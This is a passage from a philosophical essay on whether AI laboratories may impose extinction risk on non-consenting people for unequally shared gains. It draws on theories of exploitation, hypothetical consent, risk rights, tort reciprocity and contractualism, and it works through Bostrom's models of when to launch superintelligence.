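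Parfit eventually tried to combine this approach with others. According to The New York Review of Books, the "Triple Theory" in *On What Matters* favours rules that have the best overall consequences, because it would be unreasonable to reject them and we all have reason to consent to them. In the example, every division has the same total, so adding up the units gives no reason to choose one over another. Preferring the equal split would require a further reason, such as that an extra unit does more good for someone who has little.

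### Exploitation that leaves everyone better off

Philosophers who write about exploitation have argued for decades about deals like the 604–4 split. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a hiker lost in the desert meets someone who charges her $1,000 for a bottle of water. She pays and survives, so she is much better off than if she had met nobody, but worse off than if she had bought the water at a fair price. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer drew attention to exploitation of this kind, in which the exploiter benefits the victim.

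It is hard to say what makes the price unfair. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she keeps 99.9 percent of the joint gain, so the size of the seller's share is not what makes the deal exploitative. An objector therefore can't prove that AI developers exploit people just by showing that the gains are very unequal, with one person getting 604 units and the others 4. Wertheimer proposes that a fair price is the one a competitive market would set if neither side lacked information or faced undue pressure.

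Permission to endanger humanity has no market price, but one can estimate what people might get if they could withhold it. The mathematician John Nash argued that rational bargainers would choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. Two people dividing $100 would get $50 each if money is equally useful to both, since 50 times 50 is more than 60 times 40. The same rule gives each of the 100 people in the example 10 units, if the project can't go ahead without all of them. The 604–4 split looks more like what happens when one person doesn't need the others' permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that Nash took the parties' starting positions as given, and a bargain that begins from an unjust position may be unfair even if both sides reason perfectly.

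The person who takes 604 units can reply to critics that she had a right to build nothing and that the others gain from what she built, so building it can't be worse than doing nothing. Wertheimer named this the nonworseness claim and rejected it. Matt Zwolinski has defended it, partly by arguing that it is unfair to impose extra duties on someone who is already doing more than she has to.

Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, replies that the complaint was about unfairness, not a lack of benefit. In Faraci's example, an employer pays a man less than he needs to live on, although she could pay more and still make a profit. She may wrong him even though he agrees to the job and it is his best option. Even so, outsiders should perhaps not interfere if doing so would only cost him the job. Similarly, a government might be right to permit the 604–4 project when the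 only alternative is no project, and the 99 might still be right to resent the terms.

But this debate concerns workers who have accepted a job. Faraci says it would beg the question to drop that condition and claim that even a forced deal can't be wrong if everybody gains. Yet a defender of the laboratories who relies on the nonworseness claim has to drop the condition, because the 99 never accepted anything.

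"Exploitation" may also be the wrong word for what happens to the farmer. To exploit someone, you have to gain from dealing with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the Marxist view that unemployment lets employers pay low wages, but that employers exploit their workers and not the unemployed. A laboratory gains from its users, but it gains from the farmer only in the sense that it doesn't have to pay for putting her in danger. Whether that counts as taking advantage of her is debatable, but it hardly matters to someone who objects to the danger itself.

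### The choice of baseline

Whether a project benefits people depends on the baseline, the alternative it is compared with. In the 604–4 split, suppose a slower version of the project would carry only a 1 percent risk but, because of the delay, would give each of the 99 only 3.5 units. Suppose also that a rival might build the same thing first, at the same 2 percent risk, and give the 99 nothing.

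| Baseline | What each of the 99 nets under it | The 604–4 split by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 0 | +1.9 |
| Slower and safer AI | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| The same AI, with equal sharing | +7.8 | −5.9 |
| A rival builds it first | −2.0 | +3.9 |

A defender who says that everyone benefits has probably compared the project with no AI, or with the rival, while a critic who says that most people lose has probably compared it with something safer or more generous. Their disagreement probably comes from this choice of comparison, not from a mistake in either side's arithmetic.

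One reasonable way to choose is by what the decision-maker could bring about. Faraci thinks the literature on exploitation has paid too little attention to differences in people's options. The head of a single laboratory can't slow the whole world down but could share more of the profits, so the 99 may fairly hold the missing 5.9 units against that person. Several governments acting together might be able to bring about the slower version. If they permit the fast one instead, they owe people an explanation for the extra danger.

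A world with no advanced AI may be the hardest of these to bring about. It still matters as a comparison because the farmer would be living in it if nobody had imposed anything on her.

### "Others will build it anyway"

The comparison with a rival needs care, because a defender can use it to justify almost any terms. If the rival would offer the 99 nothing, even the 901–1 split looks like an improvement of about 1 unit each, although it leaves them worse off than they would be with no project at all. A laboratory with a worse rival can therefore offer people worse terms and still claim to be doing them a favour.

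The argument also works only if building first stops the rival. If the laboratory builds its system and the rival then builds an equally dangerous one, people face both risks, which together come to nearly 4 percent. Under the 901–1 split, each of the 99 would then lose about 3 units on net, compared with 2 if only the rival had built, so the laboratory would have made them worse off.

Korsgaard's discussion of lying, though not about technology, offers some guidance on how to treat rivals. Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer looking for his victim. Korsgaard thinks one may, since the murderer is hiding what he is up to and people need special principles for dealing with evil. But she disapproves of an imagined philanthropist who pretends to be taking a survey because he assumes that people would lie to get his money. She says we are not supposed to act on the assumption that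 others will behave badly. A laboratory that can point to a particular competitor about to release something dangerous resembles the person facing the murderer, while one that merely supposes somebody would do it sooner or later resembles the philanthropist.

Even when the rival is real, the comparison is limited. A laboratory that races a reckless competitor endangers the same people the competitor was endangering, who have done nothing to forfeit their protection, whereas a lie to the murderer deceives the murderer himself.

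The threat of a rival doesn't justify keeping the profits either. Suppose a robber takes $50 from you, and another robber in the next street would have taken $100. You are better off for meeting the first one, and with full information you might even have chosen his street, but he still has no right to the $50. If he had only wanted to protect you, he could have walked you home. A laboratory that builds AI to prevent something worse can perhaps charge what that costs, but profit beyond what its investors require is like the prince's gifts to his friends.

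### Scepticism about hypothetical consent

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for the right test, because an imagined agreement can't justify anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls in 1975 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a pale form of one. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares this to being thirsty when there is no water. It doesn't help that there would have been water in other circumstances. Consent is a power people have over what others may do to them, and it has an effect only when they use it.

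Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. Two unconscious patients each need a blood transfusion to survive. One is a Christian Scientist who would refuse it on religious grounds. Neither has said anything, and both have equally good reasons to go on living. Yet there seems to be some reason not to treat the Christian Scientist that doesn't apply to the other patient.

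Enoch's explanation is that we want two things from consent. One is nonalienation, which means that what happens to us fits our deepest commitments. The other is sovereignty, which means having the final say over certain matters. If he asks for the salt at dinner and his daughter won't pass it because she is worried about his health, she overrides a decision that belongs to him, even though she doesn't violate his deepest commitments. She still overrides it even if he would have decided otherwise under better conditions.

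According to Enoch, hypothetical consent can help with nonalienation, but it can't give anyone the final say. He thinks political authority depends largely on who gets to decide, and he calls attempts to base it on hypothetical consent "hopeless". A dictator whose policies matched everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictator. This seems to apply at least as strongly to companies, however they divide the proceeds.

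That leaves hypothetical consent with a smaller role. Enoch points out that consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible, so a gamble that fits what people care about may be less wrong than one that doesn't. Unequal gains could matter because people may find it easier to identify with a project that also helps them. But no share of the profits would reconcile someone to the gamble if their religion forbids risking humanity's survival. Hypothetical consent also doesn't help much with infants and people not yet born, because they don't yet have deep commitments that a project could fit.

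Another objection is that hypothetical consent may be superfluous. If the farmer would refuse the risk because she would be running it for someone else's profit, that fact seems to make it wrong to expose her, and her imagined refusal adds nothing. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* reports that Parfit considers this objection in *On What Matters*. Enoch answers it for the ordinary unconscious patient. She might have agreed to the transfusion because she feared death or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper, but the doctor doesn't need to know which, because what matters is that she would have agreed.

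He concedes that this answer may fail when the imagined consent is a rational person's, because asking what a rational person would accept may already be asking what reasons there are. The laboratories' defenders appeal to this kind of consent when they say that people would agree if they reasoned well. They may do better to argue directly that these benefits justify exposing people to this risk, without appealing to imagined agreement.

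## When theories of risk allow exposing people for others' gain

A defender of the laboratories can drop the appeal to hypothetical consent and argue that the benefits of frontier AI justify the danger. That argument depends on whose benefits count, because the farmer bears the risk while other people may collect most of the gains. Philosophers and lawyers have debated for decades when one person may endanger another for his own benefit, mostly with factories, cars and aeroplanes in mind, and nearly all of them think it is sometimes permissible.

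### Adding up risks and benefits

Professional risk analysts usually add up everyone's expected harms and benefits and accept an activity if the benefits are greater. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), Hansson objects that this rule disregards persons. He imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the country outweigh the danger to health. The neighbours bear the whole health risk and get a much smaller share of the benefits, but someone who compares only totals has no reason to object to this. They would also be indifferent between an equal split and the 901–1 split, which have the same total.

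Hansson also thinks the rule fits badly with mainstream economics, because economists usually refuse to let one person's gain cancel another's loss. Someone who combines their view with the risk analysts' rule will conclude that a rich man may keep his money from a poor woman, because sharing it would cost him something, but may endanger her against her will if he profits enough. The farmer could end up in the same position as the poor woman. The shareholders would keep their profits, and the danger to the farmer would be acceptable because the world as a whole came out ahead. A utilitarian can avoid this inconsistency by weighing one person's gains against another's losses for both money and risk, but would then probably have to favour taxing the shareholders heavily for the farmer's benefit.

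The best argument for adding up expected gains and losses is that it works over many decisions. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson accepts this but points out that it depends on a large number of accidents, and that no number of other decisions could balance out a nuclear war. The same is true of extinction, because a policy of taking every gamble with a good average result works only if people survive to take the next one.

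Even when outcomes average out, Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse to minimise expected deaths. He describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but it may be unfair to him. This objection applies poorly to AI, since an extinction risk isn't concentrated on one person. The complaint of the people who live near the Swedish factory, that they get little in return for the risk, applies much better.

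### Hansson's two conditions

Hansson starts instead from the premise that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by other people's actions. A prima facie right holds unless something overrides it, so Hansson must also explain when that happens.

A rule that nobody may be exposed to a risk unless she herself gets a greater benefit from it would be too strict. Two strangers who drive through Stockholm get nothing from each other's trips, but both are better off if both may drive. Many risks aren't exchanged between the same two people like this. Someone may breathe the fumes of a factory whose product she never buys, while using a product from another factory that pollutes somebody else's air. Hansson therefore asks whether the whole social system of risk-taking works to each person's advantage.

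He shows that this rule is too weak by imagining a society with two classes of workers. The higher class is protected, while the lower class does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The system works to everyone's advantage, but the lower class has an obvious complaint. So he adds a second condition, that the exposure must belong to "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage" (2003 wording, quoted in van de Poel (2025), *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*).

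The advantage condition is close to the net-gain test, and the equity condition is close to the fair-terms test. A project can meet one condition without the other. If one person gets 604 units and the other 99 get 4 each, everybody gains on balance, but the division may well be inequitable. An equal split is equitable but fails the advantage condition if the risk is so high that everybody loses on balance.

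The farmer's gains from vaccines, radio and better seed shouldn't count towards the condition of advantage for frontier AI. A defender might count them by treating all modern technology as one system, since even with the risk from AI, she may be better off than if she had been born before modern technology. But this argument would excuse almost anything, as long as people's lives had improved enough beforehand. The two factories belong in one system because producing each person's goods exposes somebody else to risk. By contrast, the farmer could keep her existing vaccines if the laboratories stopped developing frontier AI.

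Hansson calls the criterion preliminary and doesn't say how equal the shares must be, so the criterion alone can't establish that 604 units to 4 is too unequal. But it requires anyone defending the risk to give good reasons why a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, should be exposed to it, whereas the weighing rule requires only good reasons for accepting the risk as such. A forecast that AI will make the world economy much bigger is a reason of the second kind, because it leaves out how much of that growth will reach Ms Smith.

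### Is the right too strong?

A right against all risk, like a veto for everyone, would stop ordinary life. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, calls this the problem of paralysis, and Sobel, in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, gives the example of planes flying overhead.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick noticed that a theory of rights can't easily avoid this problem by ignoring risks below some threshold. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, there is no minimum size for a harm, and it's hard to see why there should be a minimum probability. But this difficulty hardly matters for AI. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The 2 percent chance of extinction that Scott Aaronson would accept is at least 2,000 times higher.

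Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to distinguish permissible from impermissible risks with a theory that borrows from Kant. On this theory, each person's dignity limits what others may do to her, which gives her a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons. But people also have a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others, because a general ban on those things would restrict their freedom too much. Driving is a plausible example. For other risks, general permission would do too much damage by undermining the well-being of the people exposed.

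Building frontier AI seems to belong with the risks that need special reasons. A ban would make a few thousand engineers lose a career they like, but people can lead free lives without training the world's most capable AI systems. The laboratories would then need a sufficient reason to endanger the farmer. A cure for a common disease might be sufficient if the risk were tiny. It's harder to believe that another person's profit could be, since Steigleder holds that one person may not be sacrificed for others, however many they are. But exposing someone to a small risk isn't sacrificing her, so the theory doesn't settle how large a risk a cure could justify.

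### Trading risks with one another

The American law professor George Fletcher developed a different approach, which he later described as resting on Kantian principles (*This Week's Citation Classic*, 1986). In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he argued that an accident victim deserves compensation if the risk that injured her was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks she imposed in return. Two planes flying near each other create a reciprocal risk of collision, so neither pilot has a claim against the other unless one was negligent. A plane flying over a house creates a nonreciprocal risk, because the people in the house do nothing to endanger the plane. If the plane crashes into their roof, its owner must pay even if the pilot flew perfectly.

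Like the two planes, AI laboratories endanger one another to a roughly similar degree, so none has much ground for complaint when a competitor releases a powerful system with ordinary care. The farmer is like the people in the house, since nothing she does on her land could kill everyone.

Fletcher holds that neither who gains from a risky activity nor how useful it is affects the victim's claim. A charity flying medicine to a remote hospital would owe the homeowner as much as a billionaire flying to a party would. The farmer has a complaint about the one-sided risk from AI, but it would be just as strong if every laboratory were a charity. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, comes closer to addressing the mismatch between who profits and who bears the risk, arguing that accident law should be concerned with fairly apportioning both the burdens and the benefits of risky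 activities.

Fletcher's approach also allows nonreciprocal risks. He says society may need some people to bear more risk than others, but they are entitled to compensation if they get hurt. He discusses a 1910 case in which a captain kept his ship tied to another man's dock during a two-day storm. Putting to sea would have been foolhardy, but the ship battered the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court held that the captain had acted reasonably and that the ship's owner still had to pay.

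Fletcher does excuse some people from paying, such as a taxi driver who jumped out of his moving cab to escape a gunman, although there were pedestrians nearby. A laboratory might say that competitors have put it in a similar position. But the driver faced a sudden emergency that he had done nothing to cause, whereas founding an AI company takes planning. Fletcher also accepts unavoidable ignorance as an excuse, but an executive who has published an estimate of the risk would struggle to claim it.

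The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed in *An Anatomy of Values* (1970) that people who live together contribute to a common risk pool. Each may draw on it by endangering the others if the purpose is serious enough. Someone driving a sick child to hospital may therefore put other people's lives at more risk than someone driving fast for fun.

The purpose of frontier AI matters more on this view than on Fletcher's. Curing diseases is a serious purpose, unlike making a rich investor richer, but even a serious purpose doesn't entitle anyone to impose unlimited risk on others. The farmer could drive her tractor to market every week of her life without endangering other people as much as one gamble with everyone's survival would. It would be odd to call this an exchange of risks, because the laboratories would impose nearly all of them.

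Hurd (2003) argues in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, a tribute to Fletcher, that Fletcher's theory doesn't work. One problem is that there's no principled way to sort risks into kinds. If one neighbour keeps an ocelot, which tends to pounce from high places, and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement, both create "risks from above", but so does anyone who plays golf. This is a serious difficulty for a court comparing neighbours, but it matters much less for extinction, which is a greater danger than anything the farmer creates, however one classifies it.

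Hurd also denies that risk is a harm at all. If physical events are determined, a bullet that misses by an inch was always going to miss, and the risk only reflected what people didn't know. Someone who walks under a hanging safe without noticing it loses nothing if it doesn't hit them. On this view, the laboratories will have wronged the farmer only if frontier AI turns out badly, and then there will be no court to hear her case. Hurd accepts that reckless people, such as reckless drivers, may deserve punishment even when they hurt nobody, but considers this a matter for criminal law. So a person who accepts her whole argument could still want governments to forbid the gamble.

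### "They would die too"

Defenders of the laboratories can reply that the leaders would die too, so it's unfair to accuse them of putting the danger on others.

But the pilot in Fletcher's example will probably die too if his plane crashes into a house, and nobody thinks this cancels the homeowner's claim. The risk is nonreciprocal because he endangers her and she doesn't endanger him, whether or not he also endangers himself. Similarly, the head of a laboratory and the farmer face the same danger, but only the head of the laboratory helps create it.

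Hansson remarks that it makes a big difference whether I risk my own life or somebody else's to earn a fortune for myself. The head of a laboratory does both at once. By taking the job, he accepts the risk to his own life in return for money and influence, but he doesn't thereby accept the risk on the farmer's behalf. If two people agree to play Russian roulette for a prize that only one of them can win, the winner's courage doesn't compensate the loser for getting no prize. The farmer's position is worse than the loser's, because the farmer never agreed to take the risk.

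Defenders may be making a more modest claim, that the leaders' willingness to run the risk is evidence that it's worth running. The strength of this evidence depends on what the leaders expect to gain. In the example of the 100 people, someone whose share is 1 unit should refuse the project if the risk of killing everyone is above about 1 percent. Someone whose share is 901 units would keep accepting until the risk reached 90 percent.

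Real people value their thousandth unit much less than their first, so no reasonable billionaire would accept nearly that much risk. But a larger share of the gains still gives a leader reason to accept more risk. If he expected the same share as everyone else, the farmer would have a better reason to trust his judgment, though she might still disagree with him about what life is worth or how likely the catastrophe is.

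### Prospects beforehand, complaints afterwards

Contractualists, who follow Scanlon, disagree about risk. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects beforehand, while ex post contractualists consider the complaints people would have after each possible outcome. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* names James and Frick among the defenders of the ex ante view and Otsuka among those who prefer the ex post view.

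Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they're vaccinated. There's time to produce only one of two vaccines. The first will save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of none. If doctors choose the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, but nobody knows which ones.

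An ex ante contractualist can choose the second vaccine, because it gives every child better prospects. An ex post contractualist favours the first, because some children are practically certain to die if the second is used, and a child who dies has a much greater complaint than a child with a limp. But the same reasoning seems to rule out air travel, since some people are practically certain to die in crashes so that others can get somewhere faster.

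The ex ante view also has a difficulty, because its verdict can depend on whether we know who will die. Suppose a blood test shows which 1,000 children the second vaccine won't protect. Those children now have terrible prospects, so an ex ante contractualist should switch to the first vaccine, even though the number of children who would die with the second hasn't changed. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger finds this preference for identified people troubling, rejects Frick's argument for it, and recommends an amended ex post view.

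Frick's vaccine example does not show that the laboratories' gamble is acceptable if the gains from AI are unequal. The ex ante view seems at first to favour the laboratories, because nobody knows in advance whether AI will kill everyone, so no group is singled out to die, and the gamble might improve everybody's prospects. But every child in Frick's example can expect the same benefit from the second vaccine, so there is no need to weigh one child's prospects against another's. When gains are unequal, some people's prospects may rise while others' fall.

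Suppose the 901–1 project goes ahead at a 2 percent risk.

| | The farmer, with a share of 1 | The investor, with a share of 901 |
|---|---|---|
| If the project fails | −100 | −100 |
| If the project succeeds | +1 | +901 |
| Prospects beforehand | −1.0 | +881.0 |

The project is a loss for the farmer and a gain for the investor when judged beforehand, but this contrast disappears once the outcome is known. If the project fails, both are dead, and neither has profited at the other's expense. If it succeeds, the farmer is alive and slightly richer, and her remaining complaint is that the investor got 900 units more, which she would also have if the technology had been perfectly safe.

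The mismatch between risk and gain therefore appears only in people's prospects. The objection to unequal gains thus fits more naturally within ex ante contractualism, even though that view is usually the more permissive of the two.

Ex post contractualists have a strong objection to extinction, since everyone would have a complaint about being killed. But they must say how much a complaint counts when it will probably never arise. Two technologies could each give every person on Earth a 2 percent chance of dying. With the first, the deaths are independent, so about 160 million people are practically certain to die. With the second, everyone dies or nobody does. If ex post contractualists discount complaints by the probability that anyone will have them, the second technology looks much easier to justify, because there's a 98 percent chance that nobody will have a complaint. If they don't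 discount at all, their theory again prohibits air travel.

It's hard to believe that the second technology is better, since the average number of deaths is the same and the second could also end human history. But contractualists compare individual complaints, and no individual has a complaint about never being born. They could add a separate reason to protect humanity's future, but it wouldn't come from the idea that we must justify our actions to each person, and it would have nothing to do with how the gains are divided.

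Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that contractualists can handle risk at all. She thinks many of their principles are aggregation under another name, and the rest would forbid all action unless confined to a few odd cases at the margins of social life. This does little to help defenders of the laboratories, because risking humanity's survival is far from ordinary conduct, and a principle too strict for everyday risks such as driving may be appropriate for it.

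Hansson also questions hypothetical consent to risk because nobody has shown that people who deal with risk in different ways would agree on which risks to allow. If they all followed one rule, the justification would come from that rule rather than from their consent.

### Paying people for the danger

Many people would let A endanger B as long as A pays for any damage. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick distinguished three ways a society could treat a risky action. It could forbid the action, allow it if the agent compensates the people who get hurt, or allow it if the agent compensates everyone put at risk, whether or not they get hurt.

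Compensating only the people who are actually harmed can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay, receive or award the compensation. Fletcher's remedy fails for the same reason, as would liability and insurance if they paid out only after the catastrophe. Nozick suggested that people who had been paid for bearing a risk could pool their money to help the eventual victims, but that doesn't work either if the victims include everyone in the pool.

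The remaining option is to pay people for running the risk. This can be meaningful, because a person may reasonably accept a small chance of death in return for a better life, as some miners and roofers do. But the payment has to come before the catastrophe. At a 25 percent risk, someone who values her life at 100 units should want 25 units in advance, or about 33 if she'll be paid only when the project succeeds. She should want even more if she doubts the company will keep its promise, and she might well doubt it, because success would make the company much richer and more powerful.

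Nozick thought it was sometimes unfair to pay people just enough to leave them no worse off. If I may do something to you without asking and then pay you the minimum, I keep the whole benefit, whereas you could have bargained for a share if I had needed your permission. In the example, one person could keep almost 800 units by paying only the minimum. Nozick famously defended great inequalities of wealth, so his objection here is striking. But it depends on how the rich person came by the gain, and it wouldn't apply if the other 99 had freely agreed to the price.

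*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists can't adequately explain what we owe to the victims of risky but useful practices. If each person's prospects justified the risk beforehand, those who are harmed seem to have no complaint afterward. The article concerns everyday risks, whereas Frick's examples involve large risks taken once. Extinction would leave no one to compensate, so only people's prospects beforehand could justify risking it.

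In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Madeleine Hayenhjelm proposes that it can be wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair. Extinction would seem to be the clearest example. But a pedestrian's death can't be repaired either, and few people want to ban cars for that reason. Defenders of the principle might reply that after a road death, others can still look after the victim's children and make the road safer, whereas after extinction nobody would be left to do either, however fairly the gains had been divided.

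### Which theory to use

A government that isn't sure which of these theories is right might average their verdicts, giving more weight to the theories it thinks are more likely to be true. Van de Poel rejects this because the theories have no common scale and an average isn't a reason one can give to the people affected. In his made-up pandemic example, a full lockdown scores 31 and the alternatives score 26. Someone who has to close her shop because of the lockdown could fairly ask what those numbers mean. He recommends looking for a decision that fits as well as possible with one's principles and judgments about particular cases.

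In the table below, unequal gain means everyone gains enough to outweigh the risk but some gain far more. Exclusion means some people gain nothing.

| Theory | Does unequal gain alone condemn the exposure? | Does exclusion from the gains condemn it? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing totals | No | No | Whether total benefits outweigh total risks |
| Hansson's criterion | Yes, if the shares are inequitable | Yes, unless she benefits from the wider system | How widely one draws the system |
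| Steigleder's rights | No | Probably, if the only reason for the risk is other people's profit | Whether there is a sufficient reason for the risk |
| Fletcher's reciprocity | No | No | Whether the risk is one-sided, in which case victims can claim compensation |
| Charles Fried's risk pool | No | Perhaps, if she can hardly draw on the pool | The size of the risk and the seriousness of its purpose |
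| Ex ante contractualism | Sometimes, if fairer terms were available | Usually | How the alternatives would affect each person's prospects |
| Ex post contractualism | No, though it may make the division unfair | No, though it may make the division unfair | How much to discount complaints that may never arise |
| Nozick's payment for risk | No, if people freely agreed to the price | Yes, unless she receives some other payment | Whether people get paid before a catastrophe |
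| Hayenhjelm's reparability | No | No | Whether anyone could repair the harm |

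## Models of who would rationally accept the risk

Whether people would accept the risk from frontier AI if they reasoned well depends partly on numbers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest case that people alive today would be better off taking that risk. The paper shocked readers such as Häggström because Bostrom had spent much of his career warning about human extinction.

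Bostrom starts from the fact that about 170,000 people already die every day. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure their diseases and even reverse ageing. Bostrom thinks building it is more like having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than like playing Russian roulette, the comparison critics have made. The patient may die in surgery, but without it he will probably die within months.

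### Forty years or 1,400

In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent. People who faced that risk for the rest of their lives would live another 1,400 years on average. The choice is between never launching superintelligence and launching it now, with a probability *x* that it immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

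(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

If success gave people only 20 more years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If each year after success were twice as good as a year now, the two thresholds would rise to about 99 and 67 percent.

Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows only that gambling on superintelligence raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97 percent. Life expectancy is an average, and someone who took the gamble at 97 percent would almost certainly die at once. In the forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom says that it would be highly misleading to take 97 percent as an acceptable risk on the basis of the model, and that he picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate a point. He remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between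 doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

### Waiting for safer AI

In Bostrom's second model, the world can delay launching superintelligence to do more safety work. The risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk saves more expected life than is lost to that year's deaths. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

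Bostrom then adds three refinements. He applies a discount of 3 percent a year, so distant years count for less, assumes that life after success is twice as good, and includes risk aversion, which makes each additional year of life worth slightly less than the one before. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, his formulas give the following waits.

| What people care about | Risk now 20 percent | Risk now 50 percent |
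|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Years of life, discounted | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounted years, twice as good after success | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion | About 1 year | About 8 years |

The best waiting time can depend on the discount rate much more than this table suggests. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by a hundredth each year, then without discounting it is best to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. With the 3 percent discount, it is best to wait 29 years.

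The waits are probably also too short, because the model overstates how many people would die during them. It assumes a constant death rate, so an average of 40 years left to live implies that 2.5 percent of people, or about 200 million, die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent. The real rate is lower because most people alive today are young and unlikely to die soon. If Bostrom's formula used the real rate, the eight-month wait would become about eleven years, or perhaps nine or ten after allowing for people aging as they wait.

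In Bostrom's most detailed models, the rate of safety progress varies. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends reaching that point quickly and pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he warns that a badly run pause could push the work towards less scrupulous developers or become permanent, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

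### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old can wait two decades for safer AI, but an 85-year-old probably can't. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

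Many moral philosophers give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an even earlier launch. He says this applies to poor countries too, because although their populations are younger, people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, who live much longer.

Bostrom considers what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. This view would favour waiting, because launching superintelligence would endanger young people who haven't yet had their 70 years. Bostrom replies that long lives seem less attractive now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month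 of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

A poor man dying of cancer may have a better reason than any shareholder to accept the risk from frontier AI, which is a serious answer to people who assume that only the rich could want the gamble. But he has that reason only if a cure developed with AI will reach him. Bostrom notes that the leading country's citizens might benefit more than others, and that those who launch AI successfully might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but he says these questions are outside the scope of his paper.

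### When the treatment may not reach everyone

In Bostrom's calculations, everybody gets the longer life if the launch succeeds. A commenter in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* questions this and suggests that only about 3,000 billionaires might live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005.

Bostrom's formula can be extended to cover unequal access. The calculations that follow are not his. Suppose that after a successful launch a person has a probability *p* of getting the treatment. If she gets it she lives another 1,400 years, and otherwise she lives the 40 years she would have had anyway. Her life expectancy after success is therefore 40 + 1,360*p*. Launching improves her prospects if (1 − *x*)(40 + 1,360*p*) is greater than 40, so the highest risk she should accept is

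1 − 40/(40 + 1,360*p*).

If the treatment adds only 20 years, the formula becomes 1 − 40/(40 + 20*p*). The table shows both results and the 1,400-year case under Bostrom's 3 percent discount.

| Chance of getting the treatment | Highest acceptable risk, 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
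| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the gain is enormous, accepting the risk can be rational even for someone who is unlikely to receive the treatment. At a 10 percent risk of extinction, a person needs only about a 1 in 300 chance of a treatment that adds 1,400 years for the risk to be worth taking. If the treatment adds 20 years, she needs a 22 percent chance. At a 25 percent risk, she needs a 1 percent chance of the 1,400-year treatment or a 67 percent chance of the 20-year one. But the low thresholds for the 1,400-year treatment assume that people care about distant centuries almost as much as the next few decades. With the discount, someone facing a 10 percent risk needs about a 14 percent chance of that treatment.

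A person with no chance of getting the treatment fails the net-gain test at any level of risk, however long other people would live. The farmer with no internet connection could be in this position. She might still get benefits that nobody can keep from her, for instance if AI helps prevent wars and pandemics. If that added one year to her life expectancy, she could accept a risk of up to 2.4 percent.

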